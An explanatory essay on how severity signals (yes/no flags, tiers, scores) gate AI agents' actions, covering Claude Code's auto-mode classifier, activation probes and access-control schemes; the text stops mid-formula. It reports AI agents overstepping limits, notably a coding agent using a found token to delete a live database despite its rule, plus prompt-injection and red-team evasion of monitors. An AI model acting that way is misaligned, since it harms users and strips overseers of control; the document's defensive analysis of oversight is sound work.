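# Binary versus graded severity signals for approving AI agents' actions

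## How a severity signal decides whether an agent may act

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages, moving money or changing server settings. Some of these actions do harm when they are wrong, so developers place a check, called the gate, between the model and the outside world. The gate uses a severity signal, which indicates how much harm an action could do, to decide whether to allow the action, send it to a person for review or block it. The signal can be as coarse as a yes or no or as fine as a number, and designers disagree about how much detail is worth having.

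On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup whose software car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Rental firms lost access to customer records and reservations during an outage of more than 30 hours, Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent's reply included "you never asked me to delete anything". Railway recovered the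 data within days. According to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a person who deleted the same database from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent's command took effect at once, with no option to undo it. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

### From proposal to execution

There is no settled definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology and media regulator, lists some common features: a degree of independence in planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a simpler definition, an AI system with tools that let it act. The simpler definition is useful here because a program can intercept and inspect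 each use of a tool. An action is one tool call together with its arguments. Deleting one named file, for example, is an action of the kind "deleting files".

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $1,000. The model looks up the supplier and writes a tool call containing the name of the payment tool, an account number and an amount. At this point the call is only text, and no money has moved. The program that runs the model passes the call to the gate before the payment tool receives it. The gate can use a fixed list to approve calls that change nothing, such as reading a file. For a payment, it needs a severity signal. Either the signal arrives with the call, because somebody labelled the tool in advance, or the gate produces it when the call comes in, for instance by having a second model examine the call. A rule then turns the signal into a decision.

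If the gate allows the call, the program runs the tool, which sends the money. If the gate sends the call for review, the program pauses and shows a person the payee and the amount. In some systems, that person can correct the call as well as approve or reject it. If the gate blocks the call, the tool never runs. The agent may receive the refusal as the result of the call, and can then try a safer route or ask the user.

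Railway's interface checked only whether the request came with a valid token. It did, and the token carried the widest access that Railway offers. Crane complained, in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, that such broad permissions let the agent reach from staging into production. No severity signal was involved at any point. The agent had a rule against running destructive commands without the user's explicit approval, and by its own written account it broke that rule. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions can't serve as a gate, because the action still runs if the model disregards it.

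### Four forms of the signal

The simplest severity signal is a two-valued flag. For example, the first stage of "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives a yes or no on whether to block an action. A designer can also sort actions into ordered tiers, such as low, medium and high, and attach a response to each tier. Another option is to use several flags without adding them up. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has four, including one for whether a tool only reads and one for whether its changes destroy anything.

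The remaining form of severity signal is a numerical score. For its study of agents at work, Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10, where 1 meant no consequences if something went wrong and 10 meant possible substantial harm. The researchers used the ratings to describe traffic, not to block any calls. They also warn that the scores work better for comparing actions with one another than as absolute measurements, which is a real handicap for a gate because it needs a set threshold.

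A finer severity signal can be converted into a coarser one, but not the reverse. Two cutoffs turn a score into three tiers, and a single cutoff turns the tiers into a flag. In an example from IMDA, an agent needs human approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a preset amount. The rule turns the payment amount into a yes or no, and the amount can't be recovered from that answer. So the fact that a gate ends in a coarse decision is weak evidence of how fine its signal should be.

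### What severity consists of

When people talk about an action's severity, they mostly mean three properties. Reversibility is how fully, how easily and for how long someone can undo the action's effects. Magnitude is the size of the loss if the action turns out to be wrong. Affected parties are the people who bear the harm, such as the user, colleagues, or outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Practitioners also use the term blast radius for the number of systems, records or people that an action reaches. Blast radius overlaps with the other three properties but isn't the same as any of them. For example, sending a harmless newsletter to 3,000 customers reaches as many people as leaking their records.

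Reversibility is the hardest of these to judge. The PocketOS deletion had the same name and target by either route, but only one route allowed it to be undone. Even afterwards, it was hard to tell whether the data could be recovered. The delete command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Crane wrote that three months of reservations had gone, but the data later came back. Restoring it could not undo the 30-hour outage, so the event as a whole was never fully reversible. Most actions are easier to judge. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the calls in its sample, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share is probably higher in other kinds of work, because nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files.

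Five actions will serve as test cases throughout. In each, the action is a mistake.

| Action | Reversibility | Magnitude | Affected parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a scratch file | None, if no copy exists | Next to nothing | The user |
| Paying $1,000 by mistake, with an hour to recall it | Complete for one hour, then none | $1,000 if nobody notices in time | The user |
| Making the same payment with no recall | None | $1,000 | The user |
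| Restarting a server that 40 colleagues share | The server returns in minutes; interrupted work may not | Ten working hours, if each colleague loses 15 minutes | 40 colleagues |
| Emailing 3,000 customers' records to a wrong address | None, since the sender cannot take back what the recipient has read | Large and hard to price | 3,000 outsiders |

The two payments differ only in reversibility. The scratch file and the customer records are both marked "none" for reversibility but have almost nothing else in common. A gate that stops irreversible actions blocks the scratch file and allows the server restart. A gate that stops actions harming people other than the user blocks the restart and the leak but allows both payments. A gate that stops losses above $500 blocks both payments, including the one the user could have quickly recalled. Each of these criteria is sensible, but each sorts the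 five actions differently.

### Severity, probability and authorization

Severity is a matter of how bad things are if the action is wrong. How likely it is to be wrong is a separate question. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency, defines risk as a composite of the two, an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. In the simplest version one multiplies them:

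expected loss = probability of error × loss if wrong

With a 2% chance that the $1,000 goes to the wrong account, the expected loss is $20. If the user's request was vague and the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $200, although the severity of the payment is the same. Multiplying probability by severity also discards information about how large the loss could be. An even chance of losing $10 and a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000 both give an expected loss of $5, although a quick question to the user might suit the first case and a firm hold might suit the second.

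Evidence about the probability of harm comes from different sources than evidence about its severity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker may hijack it with instructions planted in a web page or file, or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. These causes affect how likely the agent is to wrongly delete a database, but the loss is the same whichever one is responsible.

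Authorization is a separate question of whether the user, or someone else entitled to decide, has agreed to this particular action. A $1,000 payment is equally severe whether the user ordered it or the agent thought it up, but only the second needs stopping. Crane had never asked for a deletion. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier and starker case, in which an agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. Often the user has consented, but too vaguely. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. On the shared server, one user's agreement may not be enough,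 because 40 people depend on the machine.

Official guidance tends to list these ideas together. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) reports that IMDA's framework has four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. The first two concern severity. Outlier behaviour mainly suggests that something has gone wrong, so it concerns probability, and user-defined boundaries concern authorization. A gate may well need all four triggers, but a better severity scale would improve only the first two.

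### Counting a gate's mistakes

A gate's false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Sending an action for review counts as stopping it here. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. A strict gate that stops 8 of the 10 has a false negative rate of 20%. If it also stops 99 of the 990 harmless actions, its false positive rate is 10%, and only about one in thirteen of its 107 stops involves a dangerous action. A looser gate that stops 6 dangerous actions and 20 harmless ones has a false positive rate of 2%, and nearly one in four of its stops involves a dangerous action, but its false negative rate is 40%, twice that of the strict gate.

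These rates don't measure how much harm the misses cause. The strict gate's miss rate is 20% whether its two misses are unrecallable payments, which cost $2,000, or leaks of customer records, which expose 6,000 people if the lists do not overlap. Computing the rates also requires someone to classify every action as dangerous or harmless, so the test depends on a yes/no judgement even when the signal under test is a score. The server restart, for example, could plausibly be classified either way.

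### Where the positions part

Defenders of a single flag argue that an action either runs or does not, and that one well-placed threshold is easier to apply and test than several. Advocates of ordered tiers reply that a gate can also prompt a person, more or less insistently. Current practice supports them, since the Singapore AI Safety Institute finds that major agent platforms have moved "beyond binary approve-or-reject gates". People who prefer several separate flags object to a single order of severity, because it forces a designer to rank a server restart against a lost $1,000 when the two are bad in different ways. Supporters of a score argue that it keeps small differences that every other form discards and lets each organisation choose its own cut-off.

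Much of this disagreement depends on how many levels a decision can use. If a gate has three responses, a fourth level on a single scale has no effect unless some rule treats it differently from its neighbours. The disagreement also depends on whether reviewers read the prompts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic have named approval fatigue, the habit of confirming prompts without reading them, as a core vulnerability, and finer labels are of little use to reviewers who have stopped looking at them.

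The last point of dispute is whether gates fail because they misjudge severity. In its own explanation, the PocketOS agent called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", so a finer scale would have added little. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its gate for Claude Code, the gate had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. If that holds generally, adding severity levels would not prevent most misses.

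## The case for a single yes/no flag

Defenders of a single flag start from the fact that an action either runs or doesn't. However finely a gate measures severity, someone has to draw a line between the actions that run and those that don't. A designer who rates severity from 1 to 10, for example, still has to choose the score at which the gate starts blocking actions.

A yes/no approval decision can still use a graded signal, so the better arguments for a flag concern the work of setting it up and maintaining it. A flag has one threshold to tune and one pair of error rates to track, while a five-tier scale has four thresholds. Each threshold needs labelled examples close to it, where people disagree most, and each tier needs its own policy.

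A flag also makes failures easier to trace. If a gate lets a harmful deletion through, its yes/no judgement was wrong. With tiers, an investigator must first find out whether the gate put the deletion in the wrong tier or the organisation set the wrong response for the correct tier.

A gate that outputs only yes or no can still base that answer on dozens of detailed rules and the user's exact words.

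### How auto mode reaches its answer

Auto mode in Claude Code uses this approach. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a safer alternative to turning off all permission checks. In August it became the default for new sessions on most paid plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Most actions never reach the flag. An allowlist approves read-only tools, such as those for searching text and navigating code. Users can add commands they trust, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. File edits inside the project folder also go through unchecked, because programmers can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. Anthropic decided in advance to treat these edits as reversible based on the file's location. That is usually right, and although it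 would be wrong about the scratch file with no copy, the mistake would do almost no harm.

Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that stands in for a human approver. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and file operations outside the project folder. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the verdict. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them.

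The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, produces a single token: yes to block or no to allow. If the token is no, the action runs; if it is yes, a reasoning stage examines the same input again. The prompt for this stage changes only the final instruction, which now tells the model to think the case through before deciding, so the model can reuse most of its earlier computation. If the reasoning stage also decides to block, the agent receives a refusal.

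At the time of Anthropic's tests, the yes/no verdict was based on more than twenty default block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent had no basis to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Reversibility and affected parties therefore both shape the verdict, though it doesn't report either separately. Among the five test cases, the server restart falls under the rules on shared infrastructure and the customer records fall under the rule against leaks. Anthropic wrote the rules for software work, and the documented list has no entry for payments, so it doesn't distinguish the payment that can be recalled for an hour from the one that can't be recalled.

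### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Configuration | Harmless actions stopped (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 overeager actions) | Leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
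|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The pattern follows from the way the stages connect. The gate blocks an action only if both stages answer yes. The reasoning stage can release an action that the filter flagged, but it never examines one that the filter let through. Adding it can therefore only lower the false positive rate and only raise the false negative rate. What matters is how selectively it releases:

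harmless actions: 8.5% flagged × 4.7% confirmed ≈ 0.4% blocked

overeager actions: 93.4% flagged × 89% confirmed ≈ 83% blocked

The reasoning stage releases about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the synthetic leaks that the filter had caught. Over 10,000 ordinary calls, this reduces interruptions from roughly 850 to 40. It also means missing five or six more of the 52 overeager actions. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the additional missed actions would have destroyed, which error rates don't measure.

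The figures for overeager actions are also uncertain. With only 52 examples, 17% means nine misses, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, which probably makes its result look better than it is. And the set contains only actions that somebody noticed, so subtler harm could be missing.

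Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise run agents with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. Careful reviewers may be rare. In Anthropic's later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

A two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gives some support to the claim that a flag is easy to tune. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss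 rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, while its output remained a yes or no.

### Whether the gate is really binary

The classifier gives one of two answers, but the system around it treats actions in at least five ways.

| Treatment | Typical case | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a check | Reading a file, editing inside the project | A rule the user has set |
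| Runs after the classifier allows it | A routine shell command | A boundary the user has stated, such as "don't push" |
| Blocked, but a request can lift the block | Deploying to a live system | A message naming exactly this action |
| Blocked, and no request can lift the block | Sending private code or secrets to an outsider | Leaving auto mode |
| Sent to a person | Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | The person's answer |

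Anthropic calls a block "soft" if a specific request can lift it and "hard" if no wording can. A force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code, has a soft block. A request to "force-push this branch" lifts it, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

These don't form a scale of severity, although a critic could call them tiers because each has its own response. The only built-in hard block is on leaking data. Mass deletion of cloud storage is a soft block, although it can do far more damage than leaking one unimportant internal document. The two blocks differ in whether the user's consent counts, which is a matter of authorization. The return to manual approval isn't tied to severity either. Three refusals of minor commands trigger it, while a single refused attempt to wipe a live database only produces a notification.

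Defenders of the flag can fairly reply that each step in the system is a yes/no check: whether the tool only reads, whether the file is inside the project, whether a block rule applies, or whether the user named the action. On that view, auto mode is a chain of flags, each of which is easy to test. That argument holds, but it supports a series of flags rather than a single one.

Anthropic no longer relies on the general yes/no judgement for a small class of obviously catastrophic actions. In September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier still judged commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's entire home directory. By late November, Claude Code no longer sent recognised commands of this kind to the classifier by default. In a terminal, it now asks the user and refuses the deletion if they don't approve it within two minutes. Outside the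 terminal, it refuses without asking.

The refusals have become more informative too. In September, the agent in most sessions received a fixed message that the classifier had blocked the action, with no further detail. The November version usually includes the rule involved, such as data exfiltration. A yes/no flag also can't represent a missing verdict. Anthropic has moved much of the checking to its servers, and if a server returns no answer for an action, Claude Code denies it. According to Anthropic, a release on 6 November ended the automatic fallback to the built-in classifier in some sessions with telemetry switched off. In those sessions, Claude Code now asks the user about calls the server can't check or denies them.

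Other changes affect how far the early results still apply. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and the classifier runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the published error rates come from Sonnet 4.6. The limits of three consecutive and 20 total blocks remain, and users can't adjust them. Reaching a limit in an unattended run used to end the process, but now the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues.

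Anthropic also needed a graded scale to measure how much harm the gate prevents. For its August analysis, a model re-graded sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible local action, 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. A separate scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A graded scale suits this kind of later analysis because a slow or inconsistent rating does little damage there, but such a rating would hold up someone's work at the gate.

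### A flag read from a model's activations

Auto mode's classifier has to read text and sometimes reason about it, which takes time and money. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a way to produce a flag with much less computation. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a very small classifier trained on those numbers. The model computes them anyway, so running the probe adds almost no time or expense.

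The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and took activations from layer 31 of its 80 layers. Their preferred probe learns two sets of 8,192 numbers. It uses one set to calculate how much each token suggests high stakes (*r*), and the other to calculate how much weight the token deserves (*w*). For a text of *n* tokens,

score = σ(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ)

where the weights add up to 1 and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. A threshold on the score then gives the flag.

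The researchers trained the probe on about 8,000 short texts, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in matching high-stakes and low-stakes pairs. They tested it on six existing datasets, including medical notes, posts about mental health and conversations in which an AI uses tools. When given a random high-stakes text and a random low-stakes text, the probe scored the high-stakes one higher about 92% of the time. It did about as well as medium-sized language models given the same task, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

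A gate needs a threshold, though, and the results were weaker once one was set. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe detected 43% of high-stakes texts and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where false alarms directly affect users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on monitoring Google's models, cites the study as showing that probes can "reliably detect" high-stakes interactions. That description fits the ranking result better than the 43% detection rate.

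The study is also only indirect evidence about approval gates for agents. Its probe classifies the stakes of a text, which can differ from the severity of an action. A conversation about chest pain is high-stakes even if the next tool call only looks up a clinic's opening hours. On the tool-use data, the probe often underestimated the stakes of requests that looked routine. For example, a request for a share price could be high-stakes because the agent was working for a trading firm.

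McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first stage. In their experiment, the probe scored every text, and a larger language model then scored the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median. The system averaged the two scores for those texts and kept the probe's score for the rest. One combination used an 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of the texts and did about as well as that model did alone on all of them. No combination beat the strongest language model alone.

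### The missing middle

The main objection to this evidence is that the reported accuracy covers only clear cases. GPT-4o rated each text's stakes from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in each rating. The researchers labeled texts rated 1 to 3 "low" and those rated 8 to 10 "high". They discarded texts rated 4 to 7, and any rated with low confidence, from both the training and test data.

Filtering out middling cases could make a classifier look much more accurate than it is. Suppose it is right about 90% of clear cases and guesses on the middling ones, which make up a third of an agent's actions. It would be right 77% of the time overall but score 90% on a test without the middling cases. The filtering would probably keep an overwritten scratch file and a leak of 3,000 customer records, but it seems likely to remove the $1,000 payments and the server restart, where a designer most needs guidance.

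It is reasonable to leave such cases out, because if people don't agree on the right answer, a test has no firm standard for scoring the classifier. The study's own check on its labels supports this. Two human raters scored each text in a sample of the filtered test data, and their scores differed by an average of 1.7 points out of 10. When the researchers reduced the scores to high or low, the raters agreed on 78% of texts. That is modest for cases chosen to be clear, and agreement on the discarded ones would presumably be lower. Defenders of the flag can also use this result to argue against finer scales, since a disagreement of nearly two points would often move an action from one tier to the next. But noisy labels in the middle of the scale are a reason to distrust any sharp line drawn there, including the flag's.

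In practice, the flag doesn't have to settle the middle cases by itself, because the gate can pass uncertain ones to a slower check. This worked for text in the experiment with the larger language model, although that experiment also used only the filtered data. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend routing by closeness to the median in a real deployment, where a high-stakes label would itself trigger a further check.

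A first stage that outputs only yes or no can't identify which cases are uncertain and should be passed on. Auto mode works around this by re-examining every yes, but an action that gets a doubtful no runs immediately. The probe produces a score, which can identify doubtful cases in both directions. Defenders of the yes/no flag can argue that this score expresses confidence in a yes/no judgement, not how bad the outcome would be. A score of 0.5 may reflect uncertainty about whether the stakes are high, or it may reflect moderate stakes, and a gate that receives only the score can't distinguish the two.

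*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (October 2026) keeps the lightweight first check but gives it three outcomes instead of two. The paper studies a probe that predicts whether an agent's next call will disclose confidential information, and it proposes two thresholds for the probe's score. A call that scores below both thresholds runs. Crossing the lenient threshold sends the call for review before it runs, and crossing the strict one, which should happen rarely, halts the agent. The probe's scores hardly changed when the researchers altered the wording of the agent's rules, so it also flags disclosures that the rules allow, and the reviewer has to decide whether a disclosure is permitted.

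Good test scores don't guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a monitor that scored 0.94 for ranking cases, where 1 is perfect, could still make agents less successful when it intervened. The thresholds also need care, and *Pre-Crime for Agents* advises setting the strict one on harmless traffic that wasn't used to train the detector.

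The same paper finds that a second check adds little if it works from the same input as the first. Auto mode's reasoning stage does help, removing about 95% of the false alarms even though it reads the same input as the filter, but more reasoning can't supply a fact missing from that input. For the mistaken $1,000 payment, a useful second check would be to ask the bank whether the sender can still recall the money, or to ask the user whether the account number is right.

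## Levels in access control

Ordered levels have a long history in access control, the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use which data. In *Multilevel security*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson traces the American system of classified documents to an order that President Roosevelt signed in 1940. The system began with three levels, Restricted, Confidential and Secret, and President Truman later added Top Secret. The levels were originally meant to rank documents by how much harm their exposure could do. Secret meant that exposure could lead to deaths, and Top Secret meant that it could lead to many deaths.

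A single ranking soon proved inadequate. Officials began to classify documents that could cause economic harm or political embarrassment, as well as military damage. They also attached codewords to some files, so that even people with a Top Secret clearance could read them only if they worked on a particular operation or source.

### Clearances and categories

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, turned these rules into mathematics for computers that hold files of several classifications at once. In their model, every file has a classification from an ordered list and a set of categories, such as the projects it belongs to. Every running program has a clearance and a set of categories too, and stands in for the user who started it. The program may have access to a file only if both of these conditions hold:

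program's clearance ≥ file's classification

program's categories ⊇ file's categories

The symbol ⊇ means that the first set contains everything in the second. When both conditions hold, the program's label "dominates" the file's label.

The same comparison applies to two files. Suppose one is Top Secret with the category "submarines" and the other is Secret with the category "codes". The first has the higher classification but lacks the second's category, so neither label dominates the other. Someone with exactly the clearance and category for one file can't read the other. The model therefore doesn't rank either file as more sensitive. To read both, a person needs a Top Secret clearance and both categories.

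The classic scheme was therefore never one ordered scale. The famous levels did only part of the work, and the categories did the rest.

Categories can be practical even though each one doubles the number of possible labels. Four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993), describes a scheme of that size, based on common military practice, that used only 21. A designer who keeps several properties separate needs rules only for the combinations that occur, which may be a small fraction of those possible.

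Despite the structure in the labels, the model returns only "yes", "no" or "error" for each request. Bell and LaPadula wanted certainty, and the yes/no conditions let them prove that a system stays secure indefinitely if it starts out secure, every new access meets both conditions, and nobody changes the labels.

Levels were harder to use in practice. In the standard form of the model, a program also may not write to a lower level, so that a malicious program can't copy secrets to where an outsider could read them. Some systems enforce this by raising a program's label whenever it reads something more sensitive. A program that has read one file marked "Secret Crypto" and another marked "Secret Nuclear" then marks everything it writes "Secret Crypto Nuclear". Anderson warns that without a lot of care, everything ends up in the highest compartment, or the system breaks up into thousands of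 tiny compartments that can't communicate.

### Three ratings reduced to one

US civilian agencies use a scheme that rates harm more directly. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, separately rates the loss of confidentiality (someone sees information they shouldn't), integrity (someone improperly changes or destroys information), and availability (people can't get to information).

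An agency rates each possible loss as low if its effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. Harm to people is rated high rather than moderate if it involves death or life-threatening injury. The levels also cover financial loss, damaged assets and an agency's ability to do its job, so the same rating can apply to quite different harms.

A system that holds several kinds of information gets the highest rating among them for each kind of loss. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data and routine administrative files. Disclosing the sensor data would harm nobody, but false or missing readings could be disastrous. The system's initial rating is low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder could learn how the system itself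 works.

Two years later, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, added a second step, in which an agency takes the highest of the three ratings as the level of the whole system. This "high-water mark" reduces the 27 possible combinations of ratings to three levels, with one combination counted as low, seven as moderate and 19 as high.

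| Level of the system | Condition | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Low | All three ratings are low | 1 |
| Moderate | At least one is moderate and none is high | 7 |
| High | At least one is high | 19 |

The power plant's system is rated high under this rule. So is a system that holds only the police investigation files from another of NIST's examples, which are rated high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. The main risks at the plant are false readings and outages, while the main risk for the police is a leak. The overall rating doesn't show this difference, and both agencies must start from the same list of security measures, which each can then tailor.

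NIST's reason for the rule is that the three kinds of loss are linked, so a breach of one usually affects the others. That is plausible for an intruder, since someone who steals an administrator's password to read files can often alter them too. It is less convincing for an agent's mistakes. Restarting a shared server exposes no data, and emailing customers' records to the wrong address leaves the originals intact.

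The US government doesn't apply the rule everywhere. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from CNSS, the committee that sets security rules for systems such as those of the military and intelligence agencies, rejects the high-water mark and keeps all three ratings. It ties each security measure to the kinds of loss the measure guards against. The committee argues that this makes the initial list more specific and leaves less tailoring for later. By this argument, merging the ratings saves effort at the start, but agencies must do some of that work later when they correct the list.

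The merged scale leaves out privacy. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has one list of security measures for each of the three levels and a single privacy list that applies at every level.

The high-water mark has a worse problem for agents. A designer could rate the five test cases on how hard they are to undo, how large the loss is and who bears it, then take the highest rating. The ratings below are rough judgements.

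| Action | Difficulty of undoing | Magnitude | Affected parties | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a scratch file | High | Low | Low | High |
| Paying $1,000, with an hour to recall it | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Paying $1,000 with no recall | High | Moderate | Low | High |
| Restarting the shared server | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Emailing 3,000 customers' records | High | High | High | High |

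Taking the highest rating puts the scratch file level with the customer records and above the server restart, which is absurd. A loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability is a harm in itself, so a high rating for any one of them is a good reason to worry. Irreversibility only makes a loss permanent, and permanently losing something of almost no value does almost no harm. Taking the highest rating makes sense only if a high rating on any one scale would justify the stronger response on its own.

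### One identity scale becomes three

NIST moved in the opposite direction with online identity. Its older guidance gave a government service a single "level of assurance" from 1 to 4. That number covered both identity proofing, which is how carefully the service checked who someone was at sign-up, and authentication, which is how strongly they had to prove at each login that they were the same person.

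In 2017, revision SP 800-63-3 replaced the number with separate three-level scales for identity proofing, authentication and federation (one organisation vouching for a user to another).

The old scale tied together things that a service might want separately. A counselling site, for example, might need a strong login to stop others reading a user's messages, but not need to know the user's name. NIST's *Change Log* gives this kind of strong but pseudonymous login as an example of why separate scales were needed. Under the old guidance, a site that wanted the stronger login also had to demand proof of identity, and then protect the sensitive information it collected. NIST (2022) adds that the market already treated the three as separate services.

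NIST also explained why it reduced its four levels to three. The old levels 2 and 3 had very similar identity checks. For logins, the biggest difference between levels 1 and 2 was a minimum password length of six characters versus eight, a difference that modern computing power had made negligible. Level 2 also combined an identity check with password-only login, which an executive order forbade where personal information was involved, so an agency that wanted to implement level 2 properly had to implement level 3 anyway.

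The number of possible combinations rose from 4 to 27, even though each new scale had fewer levels than the old one. NIST removed a level that made no useful difference to what a service did, and added scales where services needed to make separate choices. By the same test, rating the reversibility of an agent's action or the parties it affects separately is worthwhile if the rating changes the response, such as by requiring a backup first or changing who has to approve the action.

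NIST kept the three separate scales in the 2025 fourth revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which superseded the 2017 version. It had also advised agencies against always choosing the highest level, since higher levels add complexity and ways to fail.

### Asking for more proof

A login level normally applies to a whole session, while step-up authentication applies to particular actions within it. A bank might let a customer see their balance after entering a password, but ask for a fingerprint or a code from their phone before they pay someone new. The bank has to rank its actions by severity, but it needs only as many ranks as it has kinds of proof to ask for.

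Some services also consider the user's location, the time of day, the type of transaction or how the user types. NIST calls this risk-based or adaptive authentication. In 2022 it accepted such signals as an additional safeguard but not as a way to log in, because they aren't necessarily secret and most products use proprietary methods to weigh them.

Of the schemes here, step-up authentication is most like a gate on an agent's actions, because the request itself can trigger the check. It would have helped in the PocketOS case, because the agent had a valid token but could not have pressed a physical security key on its own. NIST recommends such deliberate gestures for a closely related reason, to stop malicious software on a user's machine from logging in without the user's knowledge.

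The gesture shows that a person is present and intended to authenticate, but not that they agreed to delete this particular database. To establish that agreement, the prompt has to describe the action, as a bank does when it shows the payee and amount alongside its request for a code.

### A risk figure with three responses

Fixed rules cause trouble when people have a good reason to break them. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a paper from IBM and the US Department of Defense, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) describe organisations that handle such cases with ad hoc exceptions, whose total risk nobody can account for. They propose calculating the risk of each request to read information as an expected loss, which is the probability of unauthorised disclosure multiplied by the value of the information.

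The system allows a request if its result is below the "soft" boundary and denies it if the result is above the "hard" boundary. In between, it allows the request with safeguards, such as detailed logging, an isolated environment or a limit on how fast data comes out. Unlike an action sent for review, a request in this middle range can go ahead without waiting for a person.

The probability depends partly on how far a file's sensitivity, *s*, exceeds the reader's clearance, *c*. With the settings in the paper's worked tables, where both run from 1 to 10,

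temptation *T* = 10^(*s* − *c*) / (11 − *s*)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − *T*))

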